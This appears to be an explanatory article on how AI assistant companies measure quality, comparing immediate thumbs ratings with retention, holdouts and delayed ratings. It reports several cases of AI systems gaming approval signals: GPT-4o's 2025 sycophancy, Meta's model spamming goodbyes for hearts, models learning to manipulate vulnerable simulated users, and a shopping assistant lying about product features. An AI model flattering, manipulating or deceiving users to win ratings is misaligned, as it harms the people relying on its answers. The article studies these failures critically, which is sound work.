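# Alternatives to immediate approval as product metrics for AI assistants

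## What immediate approval measures, and how it misled OpenAI in April 2025

An AI assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, is a program that answers questions and carries out requests in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, a system trained on a huge amount of text to produce more text. Companies revise their assistants several times a year, and they use numbers called product metrics to help decide whether each new version is better than the old one.

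The most convenient metrics for a chat assistant record immediate approval, meaning a user's reaction during or just after a reply. The alternatives measure something later or harder to see, such as whether people still use the product after three months, whether the code it wrote is still in use, what a doctor thinks of its medical advice, or how people feel after a month of talking to it. Most of these cost more and take longer to collect, so the case for them depends on how misleading immediate approval is.

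### The signals and the two places they act

Thumbs are the up and down buttons under a reply. In a side-by-side preference, the user sees two replies to one prompt and picks the better one. Usage is what people do without being asked for feedback, such as how many messages they send, how long they stay, and whether they come back the next day. Companies usually measure usage with an A/B test, which gives randomly chosen users different versions of a product and compares the results. OpenAI looks at all three in small A/B tests before a launch, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

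The same signals are also used in training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and training makes higher-rated responses more likely. Each score is a reward signal. OpenAI combines several, covering correctness, safety, whether users like the answer, and how well it fits the Model Spec, the company's public document on how its models should behave. The weight given to each signal affects how the model behaves.

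Side-by-side choices need an extra step. Engineers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which of two replies a person would choose. In the common Bradley–Terry form, if replies A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the odds that a person prefers A are e^(r(A) − r(B)) to 1. Training the assistant then means maximizing

average reward − (1/β) × (distance from the original model)

where β sets the optimization pressure. At the optimum, the probability of each reply is its original probability times e^(βr), rescaled. As *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) puts it, a larger β pushes the model harder toward high-scoring replies and further from where it started. The same paper treats "best-of-N", in which a system writes N replies and keeps the top scorer, as another form of the same pressure.

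If a company trains a model to earn thumbs-up ratings and then evaluates it by counting those ratings, the evaluation is not independent of the training.

### Who clicks, and what the clicks miss

Users rarely click the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, analyzed nine weeks of logs from 372 developers who used a coding assistant inside Google. The developers rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) cites a range of 0.5% to 5% for assistants in commercial use, with ratings ten to thirty times as frequent in some groups of conversations as in others.

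Uneven rating rates are a bigger problem than the low overall rate. A 0.6% rate still gives a company with hundreds of millions of users enough ratings. But if people rate poems thirty times as often as tax answers, a version that writes nicer poems and gives worse tax answers can score higher.

Raters also select themselves. In *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023 and found that daily users were more likely than others to click the thumbs, though the association was weak. Most respondents were young, and most were men, but this may only reflect the sample, since the researchers recruited partly through developer forums. Among the 78 who had never given feedback, the most common reason was that they did not know they could. ChatGPT also did not let users change a rating after submitting it, so someone who gave a thumbs-up to a plausible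 contract clause and learned a month later that it was void could not withdraw the rating.

Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 users of conversational assistants for *Feedback by Design*. When a conversation went wrong, participants rephrased the request, started a new chat, tried another company's assistant, or fixed the flawed answer themselves. None of this produces a thumbs-down, and rephrasing adds a message, so a high message count can reflect failure rather than interest. In the Google logs, conversations in which developers sounded unhappy were also longer, at about ten turns, compared with about six for happy ones and four for neutral ones. Several of Sharma's participants also admitted to skimming answers or pasting them in unchecked when they were short of time.

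Ratings and follow-up messages give different pictures of whether users are mostly pleased. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that 73% to 76% of the ratings users gave Claude in October and November 2024 were thumbs-up, but warns that raters are a self-selected group. In the 10,000 chat excerpts behind *WildReward* (2026), about 82% of users' follow-up messages contained no feedback and 17% contained negative feedback, so almost none contained praise. Neither figure measures the share of users who are satisfied. Nam and colleagues suggest that people write back when a reply needs fixing and have little reason to when it doesn't.

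Even if more users rated answers, the ratings would still measure what users perceive, and a user can be annoyed by a correct answer or pleased with one that is subtly wrong.

### When approval becomes the target

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear when accuracy or their interests call for something else. The data are mixed on the usual explanation, which is that people prefer flattery, so models trained on their preferences flatter. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade how agreeable the replies were in three datasets of human choices.

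In HH-RLHF, a dataset Anthropic built from crowdworkers' judgments, the crowdworkers preferred the more agreeable reply 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare models, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries. In all three datasets, the two replies were most often tied on agreeableness. The preference for agreement was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user had the facts right.

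That weakens the simple story, but side-by-side votes can still favor agreeable replies. On moral and interpersonal claims that the grader judged invalid, Arena voters favored the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment annotators slightly favored the less agreeable one. Arena votes seem closer to the feedback a company collects from its own users, since ordinary people there vote for the reply they like.

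Training can also amplify a mild preference for agreeable replies. Excluding ties, the HH-RLHF choices favor the more agreeable reply by about 1.4 to 1. If two replies differed only in agreeableness, the formula above would multiply the odds of the more agreeable one by about 1.4 at β = 1 and by nearly 6 at β = 5. Real replies differ in many other ways, so this only illustrates the mechanism.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied the Love reaction, a heart that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a reply. About 0.1% of replies get one. The team chose hearts partly because they correlated with retention, the share of users who come back after a stated period. A first-day heart rate ten percentage points higher was associated with 8% higher odds of being active in days 8 to 14. The team trained a reward model to predict hearts and tested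 it on ten earlier versions of the chatbot, where its predictions had a 0.95 correlation with the change in hearts each version had received in live tests. On that basis, they recommended using the score, alongside other checks, to decide which models to release.

They then trained three versions of the model that differed only in the weight on the heart score (0, 0.1 or 0.3), with fixed weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. In a live A/B test, hearts rose 9.7% with a weight of 0.1 and 28% with a weight of 0.3, while scores from the helpfulness reward model fell by 4% and 16%. The tone became bubblier, and the model asked about half as many follow-up questions.

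The model also said goodbye more often. Users often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one in the training data. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% in the heavily weighted version, which sometimes answered gibberish with one goodbye after another.

Goodhart's law holds that a measure that becomes a target tends to stop measuring what it was chosen for. At Meta, the score still predicted hearts well enough, since users did give more of them, but hearts became a less reliable sign of good answers. Better prediction of hearts would never have exposed that problem. Han and colleagues considered the moderate version a healthy balance, so approval may be tolerable as a small part of a metric that relies mainly on stronger signals.

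Some failures would be much harder to spot than a bubbly tone. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models on approval from simulated users. Even when only 2% of those users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. Real users may be harder to tell apart than simulated ones, but a change confined to 2% of users would barely affect an average over all of them.

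### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI prepared an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users by late that month. The update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory (which lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations) and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

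The candidate then went through OpenAI's usual review. Offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of test questions, generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some of the experienced staff who talk to each new model, an exercise OpenAI calls a "vibe check", reported that its behavior "felt" slightly off. Their complaints were more about tone and style than about sycophancy. A launch test for sycophancy might have settled the matter, but OpenAI didn't have one. It gave the favorable results more weight than the testers' concerns and released the model.

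The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday, April 28 it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Besides flattering users, the withdrawn model had, by OpenAI's account, validated doubts, fueled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

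Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation. OpenAI had A/B tested a handful of candidate versions, and one that staff called HH stood out. According to four employees, users preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily. The Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, thought HH was too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users with over-the-top language. Daily return visits, which a company might cite as proof of real value, were therefore misleading too, along with thumbs ratings and user preferences.

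The reporters also found that the rollback only partly fixed the sycophancy. OpenAI went back to a late-March version called GG, but chief executive Sam Altman later described "the last couple of" updates, including GG, as too sycophantic.

The thumbs signal's share of the blame is less certain than most retellings suggest. OpenAI stated plainly that it added the signal, saw good test results, and launched despite objections from some testers. Its account of the cause is more guarded. Its "early assessment" was that the changes may have combined to tip the model toward sycophancy. It believed that together they had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. It did not report retraining the model without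 the thumbs signal and comparing the results, which would settle the question.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report more bluntly that OpenAI's teams reviewed what went into HH and found that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. This account supports the diagnosis but gives no numbers.

It's also unclear how new the signal was. In a post also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the developer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) was surprised that OpenAI had apparently not trained on thumbs in this way before. But OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes thumbs as a regular part of how the company teaches its models.

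The launch decision is a separate failure, and the evidence for it doesn't depend on what made the model sycophantic. The approval metrics scored the model as an improvement. OpenAI's concern went beyond average taste to mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behavior, and harms like those can fall on a small share of users, some time after they rate a response. The metrics could miss such harms even if they were right about the average user, which they may well have been, since the people who complained online may have been a minority as self-selected as the users who click thumbs up or down.

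In its first statement, OpenAI admitted that it "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. In a later statement, it promised to treat behavior problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B results look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give hands-on testing more weight, and sometimes run an opt-in "alpha" phase for volunteers. The Times reported that Anthropic had built a sycophancy test in 2022. OpenAI did not explain in either statement how it would measure long-term satisfaction, and by October a memo to staff had set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

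### Five questions for any replacement

Anyone who proposes a better measure, or claims to have one, should be able to answer these:

1. Does it track benefit to the user? A correlation with some other sign of approval is weak evidence. Hearts at Meta went with second-week return visits, which sounds reassuring until one remembers that HH did well on return visits.
2. How late does it arrive? OpenAI shipped five major GPT-4o updates in about a year, or one every ten weeks. At that pace a three-month retention figure for one version arrives after the next has replaced it.
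3. Whom does it cover? Thumbs leave out people who never click and people who have already left. Averages can also hide a small group that is doing badly.
4. What does it cost? Thumbs look free because users do the work. But at a rate of 0.1%, a million prompts yield about a thousand hearts, and with a million prompts for each version Meta's 9.7% rise only just passed the usual test of statistical significance (p = 0.034). Even that calculation treats every prompt as independent, though one person may send many. Most companies don't have that kind of traffic.
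5. How can it be gamed? Keeping a measure out of training helps, but not completely. OpenAI tried a handful of candidates on users and shipped the one they liked best, which is best-of-N with whole models in place of replies. The more candidates a company tries, the more likely it is that the winner owes its place to a flaw in the score.

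## Returning users as a measure of long-term value

Companies that want a better metric than thumbs ratings tend to turn to retention first, because they already log every visit, retention covers people who never rate anything, and subscription revenue depends on it. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop of 18 specialists, mainly from large content platforms and universities. It treats a return as an active choice to use the platform. For assistants, the usual long-run figure is the share of new users who are still active after three months.

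### What OpenAI says it counts

On August 4, 2025, about three months after withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI published *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*. The company wrote that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether "you leave the product having done what you came for". It also watches whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT was useful enough to come back to. It added that less time in the product is often a sign that the product worked.

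Returning users can be counted with a simple query of the usage logs. Finding out whether people did what they came for usually takes information from outside the chat, and OpenAI did not explain how it would get any. The return figure is therefore likely to have the most influence, and daily returns were one of the measures on which HH, the flattering version of GPT-4o, did well.

In BG2Pod's *ChatGPT* (2026), a podcast interview from March of that year, Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of product, was asked to divide 100 points among the company's metrics. He said he would put them all on long-term retention, since people who come back in three months must be getting their problems solved. He thought revenue would follow. Buteau, in *Lessons from Nick Turley*, quotes him making a similar point on OpenAI's own podcast in 2025, where he called a return after three months a clear sign that "we did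 something right". But the BG2Pod interviewer had forced him to choose. Moments earlier, Turley had said that there is no single thing to optimize for, and he later said the same about having one "North Star". His answer is therefore better evidence of what he values than of how OpenAI decides what to launch.

Later statements have emphasized growth again. In an interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, published as *OpenAI*, Adam Fry, who leads the consumer version of ChatGPT, said it had 1.2 billion weekly users, up from about 900 million in March, and that the company was "very focused on how fast ChatGPT is growing". A count of weekly users doesn't measure retention, because it rises whenever sign-ups outnumber departures. The analyst Evans, in *AI's metrics question*, calls it "a pretty weak metric", arguing that a product someone opens once a week isn't changing their life. OpenAI's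 October 2025 goal for daily users also concerned audience size.

### Why people come back

There is good reason to treat return visits as evidence of long-term value. Someone can misjudge a single answer, but over three months they file the tax return, run the code or send the letter, and they find out how it went. They can also easily switch to a rival assistant. If they keep choosing the same one, the simplest explanation is that it helps them. Economists use the term revealed preference for this kind of inference, from what people do to what they want.

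Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, question whether heavy use shows that people value a product. They give the example of a guest who empties a bowl of potato chips at a party. The guest may want more chips, or may hope the host will take the bowl away. Refilling the bowl could make matters worse, though refilling a bowl of salad would be fine.

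They turn this into a model of someone scrolling through a feed of posts or videos. The user has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and the reflective self's interests count as the user's real ones. Four numbers describe the situation:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self, while it is still interested.
- W is what the same time would be worth spent on something else.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
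- p is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, so that the user goes on to the next one regardless. The paper calls this "moreishness".

A session has a useful part, which lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and then a part in which the user has had enough but can't stop, which lasts p/(1 − p) items. So

average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

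and the user stays away altogether if the net benefit is below zero.

Take v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.8. With p = 0, the user looks at 5 items and gains 10. With p = 0.9, the session grows to 14 items and the gain falls to 1. Sessions are longest at p = 10/11, where the user gains nothing. Above that, the gain is negative and the user quits. As p rose, a company tracking session length would see steady improvement until its users abruptly left.

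In this model the reflective self decides whether to visit at all, so the overuse happens within sessions. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore recommend looking at return visits, which are a better signal than time spent. Suppose some users have better things to do (W = 1.2) than others (W = 1). At p = 0.9 the first group's net benefit is −1.8, so they leave, while the second group stays and scrolls for longer. Longer sessions among fewer users are a sign that a product has become harder to stop using, like chips.

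Retention still has two weaknesses, even on these generous assumptions. First, a return shows only that the net benefit is above zero. The user with W = 1 comes back every time whether the gain is 10 or 1, so retention would stay the same if the gain fell by nine-tenths. Second, W can change. Kleinberg and colleagues leave habit formation to future work, but suppose that using a product made a person's alternatives worse, say because they had stopped seeing friends or had forgotten how to write a cover letter. Under the paper's formula, the user who left at W = 1.2 would come back at W = 0.6, with an apparent net benefit of 6.6. Retention would rise even though the product had not changed.

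Lock-in has a similar but milder effect. Turley credits personalization with bringing people back to ChatGPT, since it learns more about them over time. This benefits users, but a rival starts without that information, so some will stay with an assistant they would not choose if they were starting fresh.

### A cohort of 1,000

Suppose a company gives each of three versions of an assistant to 1,000 randomly chosen new users. The figures are invented. The last column is the number of users who, on reflection, would be glad they were still using the assistant.

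| Version | Back on day 7 | Back at month 3 | Back at month 3 and glad of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 500 | 300 | 270 |
| Flattering | 560 | 260 | 230 |
| Dependence-building | 560 | 380 | 230 |

Suppose a new version of an assistant praises everyone's drafts. People enjoy the first week, but some drift away after their drafts are rejected. The new version has higher day-7 retention than the current one but lower month-3 retention, and the month-3 result leads to the right decision. Long-run retention is good at catching this kind of failure.

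The dependence-building version writes every message for its users and encourages them to bring it every worry. It has more returning users on day 7, and its lead is larger at month 3 because many users no longer feel able to manage without it. Of the 380 still using it at month 3, 150 would rather not be. Measuring later doesn't solve the problem, since the lead may keep growing.

Retention should also be calculated as a share of everyone who received the version. Evans, puzzled by a chart of ChatGPT's retention, pointed out that loyalty can grow while a user base shrinks. If a fourth version drove away all but 200 enthusiasts in the first week and kept 160 of them, a company that counted only people active on day 7 would report 80% retention, against 60% for the current version. As a share of the original 1,000 users, retention would be 16%, against 30% for the current version.

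With 1,000 users per version, even the gap between 300 and 260 returning users would only just be statistically significant at the usual threshold. To reliably detect a one-point change from 30%, a company needs roughly 33,000 users in each group, and detecting a change of a tenth of a point takes about 3.3 million per group. ChatGPT easily has enough users for such a test, but most start-ups don't.

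### Holding users back for months

A company can't get these comparisons by following its users over time, because a retention curve can't separate the possible causes of a rise. Retention curves normally fall and then flatten. ChatGPT's turns up again, and Lenny's Newsletter describes users who leave and come back months later using it more. Turley thinks people need several months to work out which parts of their lives they can delegate. That may well be right, but in those months OpenAI also added search and personalization, and colleagues and classmates started using the product. ChatGPT usage also used to dip in summer, when many people were off work.

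A company can measure the long-term effect of product changes with a holdout, a random group of users who stay on the old version for months and are compared with everyone else. Collis, in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, explains that platforms such as Facebook, which run thousands of A/B tests a day, keep a group of users out of all of them to measure the cumulative effect. One Facebook holdout lasted long enough to support a nine-year study of advertising. Cunningham and colleagues describe a common practice in which companies use one or two weeks of data to decide whether to launch a change, but hold teams accountable for results measured against a holdout over six to twelve months.

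Because an assistant is likely to get another major update within three months, the holdout tests a batch of launches rather than a single one. If the holdout group does better, the company learns that something it shipped was a mistake, but not which change. The company also has to keep the old model running on chips, which Turley describes as a zero-sum resource, and it can't easily follow people who use ChatGPT without logging in.

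*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes a subtler problem that Google's search advertising team faced. After three months, the difference between two groups reflects both how people respond to the version they currently see and how months of exposure have changed them. The team wanted to measure the second effect, specifically whether seeing bad ads leads people to ignore ads. One solution was a "post-period", in which both groups get the same version once the test ends, so any remaining difference must come from what they saw before. This works, but it gives a result only after the test has ended.

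The other solution gives results while the experiment is still running. The team ran a second experiment with the new version, choosing new participants every day from people who normally saw the old one. On any given day, both the long-exposed group and the fresh group saw the new version, so any difference between them measured what the long-exposed group had learned.

An assistant company could give an identical product to fresh users and to people who have spent three months with a new version. If the second group returns more often, using the new version has changed them. They may have learned good uses for the assistant or formed a habit, and the experiment can't distinguish the two.

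### Predicting month 3 from week 1

Most companies won't wait three months to evaluate every launch, so they look for a surrogate, an early measure that predicts a late one. They usually collect past experiments that ran long enough to show both early and late effects, fit the relation between the two, and use it to predict the late effects of new versions.

Suppose that in past tests at the imaginary company, each extra point of day-7 retention came with an extra half point at month 3. The flattering version gains six points on day 7, so the company predicts a gain of three at month 3, but retention falls by four. The relation held for earlier versions because they raised day-7 retention by being more useful, whereas this one raised it by flattering users. A surrogate works only as long as new versions affect the late outcome through the early measure, as the old ones did. As with approval,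 choosing among many candidates makes a breakdown in the relation more likely. Meta's hearts have this problem twice, because they were correlated with second-week return visits, which are themselves an early measure.

Google's surrogate held up better, probably because it measured quality. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) found in *Focus on the Long-Term* that people's willingness to click on ads depended on the relevance of earlier ads and the quality of the pages they linked to, both of which can be measured immediately. The resulting model could predict how users would react to a fairly large class of changes, but it did not cover interface changes, which the team found much harder to model.

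The model had very little data to learn from, because each data point was a whole study, usually with about three months of exposure. Hohnhold and colleagues warn that with so few data points it's easy to fit noise, especially when several studies test similar changes. An assistant company that treated each major update as one data point would collect only a handful a year.

### What search and social media companies learned

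Because of these studies, Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, even though short tests had favored more ads. Hohnhold and colleagues report that the change improved both the user experience and the business. The case is relevant to assistants now that OpenAI is piloting ads in ChatGPT.

Cunningham and colleagues collected similar reversals on other platforms from public and leaked documents. When YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but above the holdout group's after three months. Facebook instead removed many of its quality rules, such as those against clickbait, for a random group of users. These users saw about 0.4% more posts after a month, but were less active than everyone else after two years. The figures don't show when in those two years the effect reversed, so they don't establish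 that three months is long enough for a test.

Instagram used to send the notifications that people were most likely to click. Meta (2022) describes how engineers replaced that system with a model that estimated which notifications changed what users did. Instagram then sent substantially fewer notifications with no decline in engagement, so many of the earlier ones had done little to bring people in. Assistants are about to face the same issue. Turley wants ChatGPT to become proactive, and describes Pulse, a feature that prepares updates for users unasked, as a case of "the model's prompting you". A visit prompted by the company is much weaker evidence of an active choice than an unprompted one, so companies should count unprompted returns separately.

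Evidence since 2015 has also made the limits of retention clearer. Cunningham and colleagues found strong evidence that ranking a feed by predicted engagement raises retention compared with showing posts in chronological order, with effects that last for months or years. The comparison isn't clean, because the ranked feeds also include quality rules. So a platform that replaced clicks with long-run retention would have dropped some clickbait but still built much the same engagement-ranked feed. That is a problem only if the people who keep coming back to such feeds aren't better off.

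Allcott (2020) tested this by paying people to deactivate their Facebook accounts for a time. Their wellbeing rose, though they knew less about the news. Afterwards they used Facebook much less and valued it less, which suggests that their earlier visits did not reflect a settled judgment that it was worth the time. Facebook isn't an assistant, however, and many uses of ChatGPT seem more like deliberate choices than impulses. A later trial in which ChatGPT users stopped using AI provides more relevant evidence.

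Platforms also surveyed users. YouTube asked viewers what they thought of particular videos and trained a model to predict everyone else's answers. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop used surveys of this kind. Unlike thumbs ratings, these surveys reach a random sample of users, and using them in ranking can raise retention further. But one platform reported a correlation of only about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. Broader questions about satisfaction or wellbeing are closer to what platforms want to measure, but the answers seldom change enough to detect in a typical experiment.

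### Reading a rise and reading a fall

If a randomized comparison that counts everyone shows a fall in three-month retention, that is usually bad news that a company should act on. People who have tried the product and have alternatives are leaving. The exceptions are uses that ought to end, such as help with a divorce or a job search, where someone may stop because the divorce or search is over. Evans also notes that when a person doesn't ask again, the answer may have been right, wrong but convincing, or so poor that they went to Google.

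A rise in retention is much harder to interpret than a fall. It could come from better answers, habit, lock-in or more prompting to return. It may also have nothing to do with the model. Turley attributes about a third of ChatGPT's growth to removing friction, such as the need to log in. Rare harm also barely changes retention. If 10 users in 1,000 become dangerously attached to an assistant and never miss a day, retention rises by at most one percentage point.

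The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025), written about recommendation systems, argues that engagement alone is not evidence of long-term value and that companies also need to know what users say they want. It suggests outside surveys of regret as a check. A small survey would be enough for the cohort above. Asking a few hundred of the 380 retained users whether they are glad to be using the assistant would expose the dependence-building version, provided that they answered candidly.

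OpenAI's logs may already contain the data for a second check. On the day of its August 2025 post, the company began showing reminders to take a break during long sessions. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, a break returns control to the reflective self, so a user who is merely hooked tends to leave, while one who is still benefiting carries on. The share of people who stop at the reminder, compared across versions of the assistant, would be a rough measure of p and would take little effort to collect. A version that raised both retention and that share would deserve a closer look before launch.

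## Asking users later: delayed and reflective ratings

Asking retained users whether they are glad to be using an assistant shows what they think of the whole product, but not which answers helped them. To find that out, a company can collect delayed ratings by asking users about a particular conversation once they have had a chance to see how things turned out.

A company can collect reflective ratings as early as the same day by asking people to think about what they wanted and what they got before giving a rating. Someone who enjoyed hearing that their business plan was brilliant may then remember that they had wanted to know its weak points. But a shopper can't discover by reflection alone that the assistant was wrong about a television's resolution, and would have to check it or buy the television to find out.

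### How to run the survey

*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes BITE, a browser extension that collects both immediate and delayed ratings. When someone uses ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, a language model checks whether the conversation falls under one of nine topics where advice often leads to action, such as shopping, travel, job applications and relationships. If it does, a pop-up asks for an immediate rating. If the person later opens a related email, such as a booking confirmation, BITE shows them the original exchange and asks whether it influenced their decision and whether they would now rate it differently.

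An assistant company could do much the same without reading anyone's email. It has to settle four things.

The company can start with a random sample of conversations, but many have no consequences worth asking users about, so it should sample more heavily where bad answers do more harm. In Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?*, about 8% of Claude conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, compared with less than 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of use. If the company samples relationship conversations at five times the normal rate, it should count each of those ratings as one-fifth of a rating when it calculates the average.

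**When to ask.** People can run code within minutes and cook a recipe the same evening, but a job application may take weeks. Triggering the question with an event, as BITE does, reaches people at a good moment but can bias an A/B test. If the new version persuades more people to book trips, more of its users will receive booking emails, and the people answering in the two groups will no longer be comparable. Asking after a fixed delay for each topic avoids this. BITE's method of matching emails to conversations is also crude. It divides the number of words they share by the number of distinct words in the two combined, and requires a score above 0.5. An email with 40 distinct words can never match a conversation with 200, since the score can't exceed 0.2.

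**What to ask.** Three questions cover most of it:

1. Did you act on the answer? (Yes, partly, not yet, no.)
2. Did it work?
3. Knowing what you know now, would you want the same answer again?

The first question distinguishes advice that failed from advice that nobody used. It needs a "partly" option for cases like the BITE participant who used the hotels and sights from a travel plan but rearranged the schedule. The third question gives an endorsement rate, the share of people who would want the same answer. In *AI Wellbeing Dashboard*, a proposal for public ratings of AI products, the blogger amandango suggests asking people what they were trying to achieve and how far they achieved it, which would help when the assistant answered the wrong question. BITE asks whether people would rate the answer differently now, which seems worse than asking for a fresh rating because it invites them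 to change their rating.

A company that asks users for later ratings should treat people who don't reply as missing data. The labelling instructions in *Learning through Discernment* (2026), on assistants that learn from users' reactions, treat silence, sarcasm and thanks for effort alone as giving no clear verdict. This avoids counting silence as approval, but it doesn't show what the silent users think. If 5% of people reply and 70% of them endorse the answer, the true endorsement rate among everyone asked could be anywhere from 3.5% to 98.5%.

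An A/B test removes this problem only if people stay silent for the same reasons in both groups. Suppose 70% of users are happy with their answers under both versions, and 5% of everyone replies under the old one. Under the new version, 5% of happy users still reply, but only 4% of unhappy users do, because some have already left. Measured endorsement rises from 70% to 74.5% although nothing has improved, while the overall response rate falls only from 5% to 4.7%. So the company should compare response rates between versions, and pay a random sample of a few hundred people who didn't reply to answer. If 240 of them do, the margin of error is about six points, which is enough to detect a large difference between the people who replied and those who didn't.

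### How many answers it takes

The usual rule for comparing two versions is that each needs about

16 × p × (1 − p) / d² answers

where p is the current endorsement rate and d is the smallest change worth detecting. The 16 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change of that size at the usual 5% significance threshold. With p at 70% and d at one percentage point, this comes to 16 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.01², or 33,600 answers per version. If 5% of people reply, the company has to send 672,000 requests per version, or about 1.3 million for the two.

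| Change to detect from 70% | Answers per version | Requests at a 5% response rate | Requests at a 50% response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 33,600 | 672,000 | 67,200 |
| 2 points | 8,400 | 168,000 | 16,800 |
| 5 points | 1,344 | 26,880 | 2,688 |

ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, so 1.3 million requests would reach roughly one in 900 of them. A start-up would have to settle for detecting only larger changes, or pay a panel of users who have agreed to answer. A panel also reduces non-response, though people who join panels may not be typical users.

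### Simulating the outcome

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose simulating hindsight instead of waiting for it, a method they call Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (*RLHS*). They argue that a rating at the end of a conversation is partly a prediction. For example, a user who asks for help choosing a television hasn't bought it yet, so their satisfaction depends on how well they expect the purchase to go, and the assistant has just shaped that expectation.

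Let U be the total benefit the user gets from what happens after the conversation, with each later step counting for less than the one before by a factor γ. Then

foresight value = average U, given what the user now believes about the world

hindsight value = average U, given what a separate model predicts about the world

An assistant can raise the foresight value by making the user too optimistic, but its reply doesn't affect the separate model's predictions, so it can raise the hindsight value only by leading the user to a better choice. Exaggeration doesn't raise the hindsight value even if those predictions are inaccurate, as long as the errors don't depend on what the assistant told the user.

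Liang and colleagues also show that looking only N steps ahead causes an error of at most γ^(N+1) times the largest possible difference in U. As an illustration, if a step is a day and γ is 0.9, the error can be up to 73% of that difference with a two-day look ahead and up to 21% with a two-week one. This is why a short delay suits a question about a recipe better than one about a career.

The team tested the idea in three advice settings: shopping, restaurant recommendations and online courses. In each, a customer chose among three options or none of them. Every option had a price and eight features. The chatbot could see all of this, while the customer never saw the features and saw the prices only in some scenarios. The customer had one firm requirement, such as 8K resolution, and the score for the outcome, which the paper calls true utility, followed a simple rule:

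- Buying nothing scores 0.
- Buying something that fails the requirement scores −1.
- Buying something that meets it scores the cheapest qualifying price divided by the price paid.

If two televisions have 8K, at $1,438 and $1,860, buying the first scores 1 and buying the second scores 0.77.

Llama-3.1-70B, a large open model from Meta, played the customer, simulated the outcome and judged which of two shops had given better service. Under ordinary training, it judged immediately after choosing. Under "partial hindsight", it was first told whether its purchase met the requirement, and in an "oracle" version it was told everything about the options. The assistants being trained were two smaller models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, and each setting supplied 10,000 comparisons.

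With immediate feedback, satisfaction and utility moved in opposite directions during training. In the shopping test, the Llama-2 model ended with an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1 and a true utility of −0.71, so its customers would have been better off buying nothing. It had learned to claim features that products didn't have. With partial hindsight, satisfaction was 0.41 and utility was 0.18. A company choosing between these models by satisfaction would have picked the one that misled people. Utility still reached 0.12 when a weaker simulator, the assistant's own small model, predicted the outcomes.

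In the human study, 200 people were each assigned one of ten shopping scenarios and a Llama-3-8B model trained in one of the two ways. After deciding whether to buy, they rated the chatbot out of 5. Buyers then learned whether the item met their requirement. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with simulated hindsight |
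|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Nothing in the first row indicates the results in the other three. But the study took about five minutes, participants received a flat $1.10, and the researchers assigned the requirement. The study tested the effect of learning the outcome, but a delay has other effects too. Real buyers also forget what the assistant told them, get used to what they bought, or never notice that a feature is missing.

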